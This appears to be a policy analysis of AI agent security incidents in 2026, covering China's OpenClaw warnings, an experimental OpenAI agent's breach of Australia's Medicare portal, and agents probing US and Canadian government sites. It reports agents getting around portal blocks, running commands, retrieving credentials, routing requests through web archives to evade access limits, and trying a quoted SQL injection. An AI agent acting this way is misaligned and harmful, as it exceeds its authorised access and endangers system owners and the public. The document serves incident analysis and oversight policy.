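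The centre also analysed 3,016 plug-ins from ClawHub and found malicious code in 336, or about 11%. It found that 2.9% fetched instructions or code from an outside server each time they ran. Checking such a plug-in once may not be enough, because whoever controls the server can change what the plug-in does afterwards.

The police centre was probably out of date when it wrote that OpenClaw by default accepts connections from any address and requires no login. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes the default as accepting only local connections, while Shanghai Jian Qiao University attributes the open setting to older versions. Cruz found that every version since the final renaming in late January had required a password or token. The warning still applied to many installations, because people kept running old versions and a reverse proxy can defeat the login.

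CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China followed with longer guidelines on 22 March. The guidelines advised individuals to run OpenClaw on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment with no sensitive personal data (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). They also addressed companies, developers and cloud providers.

### Limits on offices and banks

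The notices of 10 to 13 March were all advisory, and private users did not have to act on them. None set a deadline, a penalty or a duty to report back, even where the wording was as firm as "strictly forbidden".

Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported on 11 March that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Several of these employers told staff to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that some bans covered personal phones on the company's network. The reports rely on unnamed people who knew about the notices, and the rules seem to have varied between employers.

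Staff declarations could reveal agents that an internet scan would miss, such as one on a bank employee's laptop behind the bank's firewall. An employer can require them, whereas CNCERT was only advising the public. The method depends on employees admitting that they use the agent, and it leaves out most private companies. Liao and Chen reported that some brokerages were already trying OpenClaw for research and report-writing, while banks restricted access to it. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance.

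### Counting exposed installations

Nobody has to register an OpenClaw installation, so most public figures come from internet scans. A scanner tries to connect to OpenClaw's usual port, 18789, at every public internet address and examines the replies. Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" and found 21,639 on 31 January, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. This search misses pages that display a newer name. Application fingerprinting is more thorough because it also compares technical headers and security certificates, which can identify the software whatever the page title.

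The total also depends on whether one counts installations or addresses. The security firm SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations on 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) cites a later SecurityScorecard figure of 135,000 and gives the result of CyberDesserts' own search of Censys data at the end of March.

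| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Installations worldwide | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Page title |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight, in Cruz | More than 30,000 | Daily scans of one port, added together |
| February | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 | Internet scan, still rising at publication |
| February, later figure | SecurityScorecard, in CyberDesserts | 135,000 | Application fingerprint |
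| 13 March | Police ministry centre, in Huanqiu | More than 200,000 | Unexplained "monitoring data" |
| 31 March | Censys data, in CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Application fingerprint, replies from that day or the day before |

Adding up scans over several weeks produces a much larger number than a single day's scan. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) is a year-long study of exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models. It found that about 775 addresses entered the exposed population each day and 761 left, and that 26.4% appeared on only one day. If OpenClaw follows a similar pattern, a cumulative count will include many machines that have already gone offline. That might explain part of the gap between the police centre's 200,000 and the 63,070 in the Censys data less than three weeks later, but the centre did not publish enough detail to check this.

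An internet scan also misses the many agents behind a home router or company firewall, and others that use a private network or a tunnelling service such as Cloudflare's. The police centre's claim that 85% of installations were exposed is therefore hard to interpret, because a scan cannot count the unexposed ones.

Visible deployments aren't necessarily easy to hijack, since Censys found that most of the panels it reached still required a token. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* flags 35.4% of deployments as vulnerable, but Infosecurity Magazine reported 63% from the same firm's research. The two figures may use different definitions or come from different times, as the total number of deployments was growing while the firm worked. Scans of this kind don't show which accounts the agent can use and which plug-ins it has loaded, which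 matter most for the damage an attacker could do.

The owners of exposed installations are also hard to identify. Of the installations Bitsight could match to an industry, it assigned about 94% to technology companies, largely because cloud providers own the addresses their customers use. A CERT that spots an exposed agent would usually have to ask the provider to contact the customer. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, already works this way for other software. It scans for exposed or misconfigured machines and reports them to the network's owner or the national CERT, according to its *Common Questions*.

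### Whether the warnings worked

CyberDesserts compares the February figure of 135,000 with the 31 March figure of 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks. The comparison is weak because the figures come from two companies with different scanners. Censys' own figures rose from 21,639 at the end of January to 63,070 at the end of March, although it had also changed its method. Even if exposure did fall, it would be hard to attribute this to the Chinese notices, because security companies had been publicising the problem since January.

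Two copies of Bitsight's live page, *Openclaw Products Global Footprint*, allow a slightly better comparison. The earlier copy lists 36,350 installations in China and the later one lists 21,241, a drop of 42%. However, Bitsight's scanner also detected less in China overall. Its total for all products there fell by 31%, from 42.2 million in *All Global Observations Footprint* to 29.3 million in *Groma Explorer*. Relative to those totals, OpenClaw's presence in China fell by about 16%, compared with about 6% in the United States. That is consistent with a modest effect from the warnings, but the copies are undated, so the fall cannot be tied to March.

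Use of the agent seems to have continued. ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026), a digest of Chinese coverage from March to May, includes reports of synchronised OpenClaw events in three cities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* quotes someone who thought that workers at many Chinese companies might lose their jobs for not using OpenClaw. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that some employers were pressing staff to use the agent despite CNCERT's warnings.

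It is less clear what happened to the subsidies. Liao and Chen listed the local offers the day after CNCERT's alert, and on 12 March MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) still described local governments as enthusiastic about the tool. Neither mentions a city withdrawing its support. The cities may have seen no conflict between the subsidies and the national notices, which asked people to use OpenClaw more carefully but did not ask the general public to stop.

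Wei Liang, deputy head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, cautioned that installing the latest version of OpenClaw would not remove its security risks, according to Huanqiu's *官方频发“龙虾”风险提示,360推出OpenClaw安全部署指南*. The agent would still make its own decisions, use system resources and load plug-ins of uncertain origin. Variants of OpenClaw have similar problems. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), 113 of 205 attacks on a variant called QClaw succeeded, including 85.7% of attempts to steal credentials. A government scan for OpenClaw's fingerprint alone could easily miss such variants.

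### Warnings in other countries

ThaiCERT repeated CNCERT's alert on 16 March in *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) and attributed it to the Chinese team. ThaiCERT had already published its own notice about malicious plug-ins on 4 February and a general warning, *OpenClaw* (2026), on 25 February. Belgium's cybersecurity centre had also warned about critical flaws in the agent by February, when Techzine covered SecurityScorecard's research.

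The Western Australian advisory of 9 March, a day before CNCERT's alert, was much narrower. The centre listed six CVE identifiers and the affected versions, and said it knew of no exploitation on the state government's networks. An administrator could act on the advisory in minutes, but it would not have helped anyone who had installed a malicious plug-in. Singapore's guidance came later and was closer to a manual. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published by the country's media and technology regulator on 14 May, covers how to deploy OpenClaw responsibly. Two weeks later, Singapore's cyber agency drew attention to it in CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026).

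### Coordinated monitoring or late advice

China arguably responded quickly. The industry ministry issued a warning within about a week of the agent's sudden growth, and in March four bodies published notices within four days. They divided the work sensibly between ordinary users, factories and the wider internet, and the industrial centre referred its readers to NVDB's list instead of writing its own. The warnings also reached individual institutions. *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, included a command to test whether port 18789 was open and an instruction to set a token of at least 32 characters.

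But by 10 March the version that fixed the critical flaws was nearly six weeks old, and ThaiCERT had publicised the malicious plug-ins five weeks earlier. CNCERT noted that the main domestic cloud platforms were already offering one-click installation. Much of the advice, such as closing ports, limiting permissions and installing patches, would apply to almost any program on a server. General advice can still be useful when so many users are beginners, but CNCERT needed little knowledge of what was happening on Chinese networks to give it.

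The March notices were better as public warnings than as vulnerability monitoring. Only the police centre published counts of installations and harmful plug-ins, and it did not explain its method well enough for outsiders to repeat the counts and see whether anything had improved.

A binding order to three cloud companies was probably the biggest missed opportunity. It would probably have secured more machines than further advice to individual users. In the Censys data for 31 March, Tencent (14,000), Alibaba (about 12,000) and Baidu (5,400) hosted about half of all exposed installations. Cloud companies can contact their customers, and those that offer one-click installation can choose safer settings for it. Alibaba did publish instructions, *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now*, but customers had to find and follow them. The 22 March guidelines called on cloud providers to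 assess security and strengthen the basic protection of their servers.

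## The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal

The Chinese notices of March 2026 advised people on how to run an agent safely. Such advice would not have helped Services Australia, the government agency that operates Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. In June, an OpenAI agent that had no connection with the agency entered its Medicare statistics portal, ran commands there and retrieved files that were not public. Services Australia learned of the breach only when OpenAI emailed it almost three months later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called the breach possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

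The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was using for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). It had not been deployed, and no customer had access to it, so a government that monitored only released products would have missed it.

### What the agent reached

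OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which researchers use to look up aggregate figures. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had blocked the agent, but the agent "found a way around those blocks".

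In a public apology on 29 September, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said the model had run commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and written files to the server. However, OpenAI had told Services Australia in its first email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The discrepancy matters because an organisation should replace exposed credentials immediately. Unless OpenAI corrected itself privately, the agency went 19 days without being told that its credentials had been exposed.

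Accounts also differ on what the agent wrote. OpenAI mentioned one small test file in its email, Services Australia reported files on an internal server, and Albanese spoke of data in a database. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, suggested that the files might be chart images of a kind the portal had produced automatically since at least 2018. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's logs, which could show what it wrote.

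OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The finding about records and personal information is easy to believe, because the portal doesn't hold individual private or financial data, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It is harder for outsiders to check whether the agent deleted anything or kept a way back in. Albanese said the available evidence showed no wider compromise of the agency's network, but the investigation was still under way when he spoke.

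### A flaw that was already there

The Record examined archived copies of the portal and questioned whether the agent had broken in. An upgrade in March 2025 had enabled guest access, so the agent may have used the portal as its designers allowed. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record it was still unclear whether this was a hack. These doubts look weaker now, because OpenAI has since disclosed that the model ran commands and retrieved credentials, and Services Australia's staff have confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability. Guest access might explain how the agent obtained statistics, but a guest should not be able to run commands on the server.

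The flaw existed before the agent exposed it. The portal was an old system, and anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. OpenAI has an interest in stressing the portal's weakness, but the agency did fail to find the breach in nearly three months.

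The best way to protect other agencies depends on where the flaw was. If it was in a commercial product, the vendor could fix it and a CVE record could warn other users. If it was in the portal's own code, a public record would help few people, and agencies would do better to look for similar mistakes in their own old systems. In late September, the government ordered departments to urgently review the security of their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, also asked officials to move the portal's data to data.gov.au, a newer and better-protected platform.

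OpenAI's agents had dealings with at least three other Australian systems:

- **Victorian Department of Health:** The agents found an exposed access key for a reporting system and retrieved settings and survey totals. OpenAI says it is unclear whether these should have been accessible.
- **New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research:** A public mapping tool gave an agent configuration data and logs.
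- **Australian Institute of Health and Welfare:** The agents retrieved statistics that appear to have been public. Their attempts to get past access controls failed.

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles initially said that these interactions appeared to be "entirely normal", but that was too generous, because an exposed key is a vulnerability even if the agent that found it broke no rule, and the failed attempts at the Institute were near-misses. OpenAI did not tell the Institute until 24 September, the day Australians learned of the Medicare breach. It said the activity had fallen below its disclosure thresholds, but did not specify those thresholds in its apology.

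### How the news travelled

On 23 November, Gallagher tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from these documents. The table combines that timeline with later dates from Bot Mutiny.

| Australian date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
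| By 12 August (11 August in the US) | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Agency staff find the email during a daily sweep of the inbox |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, and the agency notifies the Australian Signals Directorate |
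| 19 September | By this date, nine days after the email, the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute know |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

News of the breach took about 93 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to tell the agency. The remaining nine days passed inside government. Albanese criticised the 84-day delay before OpenAI told the agency. That figure is counted from the US date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, so it would be one day shorter if both dates used the same time zone.

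### The 54 days before discovery

OpenAI found the breach only after the agent had finished working, in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It had started the review after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The Medicare breach might otherwise have stayed hidden for much longer.

Automatic checks during each run could have shortened this period the most. If the agent's harness had flagged commands to an outside server, someone at OpenAI could have stopped the run and contacted the portal's owner that day. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security said in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) that even one of the best-resourced AI companies had failed to see its own agent probing someone else's system, and concluded that other organisations would need dedicated monitoring too. Checking every run costs money, but so does searching the records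 afterwards. In October, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review and using about 7,000 specialised processors to search some 50 petabytes of data.

Services Australia could also have caught the agent. An alert for unexpected commands on the portal's server might have led an analyst to investigate in June, and the agency already had a round-the-clock security centre. An alert for new files would have been less useful if The Record is right that the portal routinely created image files. Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach.

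### The 30 days before notification

OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to the affected organisations, and that it had since learned to notify them even with partial information. In its apology, OpenAI said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

Services Australia didn't need OpenAI's finished investigation to start its own. A short message giving the portal's name, the time of entry and a description of the weakness would have been enough, and the email it eventually received was only five paragraphs long. Checking first has some value, since OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and vague or mistaken warnings would waste their time, but the flaw remained open during the delay to anyone who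 found it.

A legal time limit would probably have removed most of this delay. If OpenAI had been required to send a first notice within three days of discovery, the agency would have heard by about 14 August, nearly four weeks earlier. Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, told the same inquiry that his company would already notify Australian authorities within days of detecting such activity. Anthropic said it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems by its own models and found none, so it has not had to do so in a comparable case.

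Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, which OpenAI's security team had recorded about three weeks earlier.

### The nine days inside government

OpenAI sent its notice to an address that researchers normally use to report possible vulnerabilities, as TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* noted. Albanese called this way of notifying the government unacceptable. The address was sensible in one respect, because the portal did have a vulnerability and the inbox belonged to the people who could fix it. But OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already broken into a government server, so it should also have telephoned someone, or at least told the national cyber agency.

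The email waited about 36 hours for the daily sweep. Staff began sorting it on Friday afternoon but did not start validating the flaw until Monday. They confirmed it by Tuesday with the help of penetration testers, specialists who attack systems with the owner's permission, and began repairs while the investigation continued. Two working days is a reasonable time to check an unexpected claim from outside. Frequent automatic screening of the inbox for urgent reports could have saved the first day and a half, and weekend cover could have saved two more days.

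The last four of the nine days are harder to excuse, because the Australian Signals Directorate, which includes the national cyber centre, had the report on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute, the National Office of Cyber Security and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not receive it until the nine days were up. The AI Safety Institute is the government's specialist body on AI model behaviour, so it was well placed to ask OpenAI whether the same model had visited other sites. A standing instruction to copy any report involving an AI agent to the Institute and the Coordinator could have cut those four days to a few hours.

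The tabled messages show that after the news had spread, some staff were concerned that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

### The rapid review

Albanese announced a taskforce and an urgent review on 24 September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the work, with the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Services Australia. Services Australia therefore helped to review a breach of its own portal, alongside several of the bodies that had received or waited for the notice. This gave the reviewers good access to the facts, but the review was not independent.

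PM&C's *Terms of Reference* called for recommendations on how companies and agencies should report incidents, who in government should receive the reports, and whether existing laws and penalties were adequate. It also covered vulnerabilities that AI identifies, even where no incident has occurred. A reporting system with that scope could have covered both the exposed key in Victoria and the Medicare breach.

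On 10 November, the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It did not publish the report or its findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Marles said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". That may be true of the government as a whole, but it is hard to reconcile with Services Australia's failure to detect the breach. Without the findings, the public can't tell how the reviewers explained that failure.

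The reviewers recommended some measures that would help agencies against any kind of intruder, namely stronger basic defences, AI training for staff and fewer government systems reachable from the internet. They also asked the agencies responsible for national crisis plans to consider how AI could affect the hazards in those plans and to propose changes by the end of 2026. OpenAI offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from a $1 billion fund. It also set up its own Australian taskforce, which it expects to finish by the end of the year.

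### The planned law

The recommendation on reporting AI incidents asks the Australian government to "consider" compulsory reporting with time limits, covering cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (actions that a model's developer did not intend). It creates no duty and sets no start date. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* went further, reporting that Australia would make companies report immediately when their models "go rogue". For now, OpenAI and Anthropic can decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, as both acknowledged to parliament, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Both companies said they would welcome a compulsory scheme.

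The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six obligations that ministers are considering for AI companies:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
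- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond when standards and rules change

The law's mention of development is essential. If the law covered only released products, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the Medicare breach.

Rapid notification would mainly address the 30-day part of the delay. A time limit that starts when a company discovers an incident would not shorten the 54 days before discovery, and it could give companies a reason to look less carefully. The government would need to pair the time limit with a duty to monitor agents during testing, which the first obligation might provide if the detailed rules are specific enough. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the length of the reporting period was still unclear, and that national AI standards due by the end of 2026 would set out how to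 notify the government. The method could be as simple as one staffed contact point, which would help reduce the delay inside government.

The reviewers also recommended considering a new "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke argued that nobody should be able to claim they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The AI researcher Toby Walsh also wanted criminal liability for the people in charge, because he thought AI companies were too rich for fines to deter them.

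Criminal liability could make the reporting problem worse, however. A company that fears prosecution has good reason to let its lawyers examine every detail before it sends a notice, and OpenAI took 30 days to send one without that threat. The reviewers seem to have recognised this danger, as they suggested protecting companies that promptly disclose incidents and near-misses, along the lines of Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules. Those rules restrict what agencies can do with information that companies share about a cyber incident. The protection should probably cover the act of reporting but not the conduct that led to the incident, or a careless company could avoid punishment by reporting quickly.

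OpenAI is not expected to face penalties for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics wrote that the agent had broken no current law, but the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. He also avoided saying whether the proposed laws would have covered the June breach.

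A new AI safety regulator would enforce the obligations and could impose what Albanese called significant penalties. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments of models, but the reviewers only asked it to consider what capacity it would need for technical research and evaluation. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked where the people for this work would come from. It wants the government to set competence requirements for people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents.

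## How outside researchers found agents probing government websites

Australia learned about the Medicare breach from OpenAI, whose agent had caused it. Canada and the US Department of Education learned about failed attacks on their websites from Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab that had found evidence of the attacks in public records. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published on 30 September, gives the details.

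Someone was probably testing the agents that visited the Education Department, because their requests match a published test question. It was unclear at the time of publication who ran the agents that visited Canada's national archive, or whether those agents were deployed or being tested.

### The public trail

The agents left a trail because they sent many of their requests through free services on other websites. One was Arquivo.pt, Portugal's national web archive. Its ArchivePageNow feature visits a web address that a user submits and keeps a dated copy of the page. An agent can ask the archive to save a page and then read the saved copy. The target's server receives the request from the archive, so the agent may get through even if its own connection can't reach the site. But the archive keeps the full address, including any search terms or commands that the agent put in it.

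The other service was urlquery.net, which opens suspicious links and reports what it finds. A week earlier, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had released tens of thousands of urlquery.net records that apparently came from agents, in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. In a case from 6 March, an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a small program into a web address. Thousands of requests from mid-April onwards used the same technique.

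Such persistence is one sign of an agent. A criminal's scanner typically tries the same few attacks on thousands of sites and doesn't search for Thai statistics. The visitors in these records were looking for one obscure fact and changed their method whenever something failed. A patient person with a script could leave similar traces, so the researchers also tried to identify the question the visitor was trying to answer.

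Outside researchers found that agents' requests to the Education Department's civil rights site matched a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's public benchmark of web-search tasks. The question is about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students who reported race-related bullying in 2017–18. The site identifies years, measures and states by number. Agents requested year 9 (2017–18), measure 130 (victims of race-related bullying) and states 11, 28, 41 and 46 (the four in the question). The agents often worked out these codes by trying numbers in order.

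The match is convincing, although one supporting figure is weaker than it looks. Cable and colleagues write that 99.6% of a group of more than 10,000 requests used a combination of the three codes, and conclude that the senders were working on this question. But the example they link to is for a different year, measure and state, so the figure may include every request that filled in the same three fields. Many other questions about the site's data would also require those fields.

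### What the agents tried

On 17 June the agents sent the Education Department site more than 200,000 requests. They entered odd values for the state, such as 0, -1, 999 and an empty field, and within 40 seconds tried "1 OR 1=1", a textbook SQL injection. The attempt failed. If a site pastes that text straight into its database command, the database looks for records where the state is 1 or where 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so the database returns the records for every state.

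It is hard to say exactly when the agents began probing for weaknesses. One of the earlier values was "1,2", which could have been a test for a weakness or a clumsy request for two states at once. The researchers concede that they can't tell what the odd values were for without seeing the agents' reasoning.

In the Canadian case, the agents were using Library and Archives Canada's collection search to look for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Arquivo.pt captured 899 requests, 13 of which contained attack text instead of an ordinary query.

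| | Library and Archives Canada | US Department of Education |
|---|---|---|
| Date of activity, 2026 | 28 May and 9 June | 17 June |
| Requests found | 899 | More than 200,000 |
| Attack attempts found | 13 requests | One basic SQL injection |
| Share of requests | About 1.4% | Less than 0.001% |
| Transluce told the government | 28 September | 25 September |
| Time since first activity | 123 days | 100 days |

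The same researchers found agents using tactics more aggressive than ordinary browsing, but short of hacking, on websites of the White House, several federal departments and agencies, and five US states. Some of these tactics broke the sites' usage policies. The researchers found no case in these records of an agent obtaining non-public information. The records cover only what passed through two services, so an agent that attacked a site directly would not appear in them.

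### What the governments confirmed

The Education Department responded the day Transluce contacted it. Its system reviews had found no evidence of impact on its website or databases, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026).

*AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada's national archive* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Transluce notified the Canadian government on a Monday. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security responded publicly that Tuesday, a day before the researchers published. Business Standard's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* reports that the Centre said it was aware of reports of suspected AI agent activity and saw no indication that anyone had compromised government systems. The wording suggests that the Centre had heard about the activity from outside.

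Both governments therefore supported the finding that the attacks had failed, but neither confirmed that AI agents were responsible. Their reassurances also depend on how much evidence they still had, because an agency that deletes its server logs after 90 days could not have checked the original requests in either case.

### Finding an attack in ordinary traffic

Canada's cyber agency also said that public government sites routinely receive requests like these (Nichols, 2026, *"No indication" AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt*). This is true, and it explains how the requests could have gone unnoticed. Help Net Security's *Edge systems take the brunt of internet-wide exploitation attempts* (2026) reported that the security company GreyNoise, which runs sensors in more than 80 countries, recorded about 212 malicious sessions a second in the second half of 2025,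 a rate at which 13 hostile requests would arrive in less than a tenth of a second.

The archive's search tools were already under strain from visitors that were harmless or simply made too many requests. Library and Archives Canada's *Technical strain affecting our search tools*, a 2025 notice, blamed outages on data-collecting bots that sometimes sent hundreds of requests a minute. If bots had sent 300 a minute throughout the two days in question, they would have made 864,000 requests, and the 13 hostile ones would have been about one in 66,000. The 1.4% figure is so much higher because Arquivo.pt had already separated the agents' requests from everyone else's.

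A filter can easily catch "1 OR 1=1", since security products have scanned for that phrase for years. Deciding which alerts a person should investigate is harder. If a filter wrongly flagged one ordinary request in a thousand, the Education Department's 200,000 requests would produce about 200 false alarms alongside the real one. Even the real one would look like an amateur's idle attempt unless the analyst saw the requests around it and recognised the benchmark question.

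Counting requests isn't enough to identify an attack either. Spread evenly over a day, 200,000 requests come to about 140 a minute, no more than the Canadian archive had complained of from ordinary bots. A limit on requests would have protected the department's server from overload, but it would not have revealed that the visitor had tried an attack.

Security staff have good reasons to give failed probes low priority. In late November, Canada disclosed that attackers who appeared to be using AI tools had been active in its networks for weeks. A related breach of its export-permit system affected 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says*. People were behind that attack, and it was much more serious than a failed probe. But if every agency discards its failed probes separately, no one will notice that the same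 agents are trying several governments' sites. Transluce noticed because it looked at the go-between, where requests to many sites appear together.

### Why Transluce would not name OpenAI

Cable and colleagues had attributed earlier attacks to OpenAI with some confidence. They linked attempts on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and on Data USA, a public statistics site, to a swarm of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own, based on shared targets, tactics and timing. They also found that use of one technique on urlquery.net collapsed on the same day as the swarm's activity on a wiki, as one would expect if the same company had stopped both. They did not directly link a third attempt, on the University of New Mexico's digital library, to the swarm.

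In the Canadian archive case, the researchers' only evidence pointing to OpenAI was that the agents behaved like others already linked to the company. They used Arquivo.pt, searched aggressively for obscure information and probed for weaknesses at around the same time. Another developer's agents could behave the same way. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists later cases in which MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs. It marks other cases "model and operator unknown". The researchers were right to be cautious, because a wrong accusation could send a government to the wrong company while the real operator continued.

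The evidence was better for the Education Department, and Transluce said those agents appeared to come from OpenAI. The group of more than 10,000 requests mentioned above carried a tag beginning with "oai". In the published example, a timestamp from about 16 seconds before the archive saved the page follows those letters. Programs often add a timestamp to make each address unique, so that they don't get an old stored copy. The sender probably didn't mean the tag to identify anyone, which makes a deliberate attempt to frame OpenAI less likely. Still, someone outside OpenAI could have downloaded the benchmark and added the same letters.

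OpenAI said it was investigating the Education Department case. It was also reviewing the Canadian findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that OpenAI confirmed incidents from its own review, in which an agent had used login details found online to reach public Census Bureau data and other agents had posted public Securities and Exchange Commission data on a forum. Transluce could not establish that OpenAI was behind activity on Navy, Justice Department and disease-control sites, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*.

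The simplest remedy would be for developers to keep a searchable record of every outside address their agents request. Transluce's data include the address and time to the second, so a company with this record could confirm or rule out its involvement within hours. Arquivo.pt may also have server logs showing who asked it to save the pages, and Canada could ask Portugal for them. Both methods work only after someone has noticed a problem, and the first relies on the company to answer honestly.

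### Agent identifiers

A more ambitious approach is to make agents identify themselves as they act. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes "agent infrastructure", meaning shared technical systems outside the agents that shape how agents interact with the world. Three of its proposals concern attribution. Identity binding ties an agent or its actions to a person or company that can be held legally responsible. Certification lets others check claims about an agent's behavior or capabilities. An agent identifier distinguishes one running agent from another and can include information about that agent, such as its certificates.

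They also propose separate channels for agent traffic, ways for people to step in, incident reporting, and rollbacks that undo an agent's actions. If each request had carried an identifier, the Canadian archive could have blocked one misbehaving agent without blocking every visitor from the same company. It could also have sent the identifier to the developer on 28 May, and other agencies could have searched their logs for it.

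A name alone would not reliably identify an agent, because others can copy it. In August 2026, GreyNoise found scanners that used the names of web crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies while searching for passwords and keys. The scanners used six crawler names from the same 824 internet addresses, none of which was on the companies' published lists, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (2026). Sites can detect this fraud by checking the address as well as the name. A cryptographic signature would be stronger, because an impostor would need the developer's secret key to forge it.

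Neither check would have worked in Canada without help from Arquivo.pt. The request reached the library from Arquivo.pt's address, and a signature on the agent's message to the archive would have gone no further. Go-between services would have to pass the identifier on, or at least record it. This matters a lot because these agents used go-betweens to get around limits on their access.

### Privacy, evasion and open-source agents

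If every website could read the same identifier, sites could use it to track an agent's user. Someone who sends an agent to look up a disease, a divorce lawyer and a trade union may not want those visits connected. A sensible design would show each site a different number and let only the agent's provider match it to a customer, under legal safeguards. The provider would still have a revealing record. Developers could start with agents in training or testing, where the privacy objection is weak because no customer's private life is involved.

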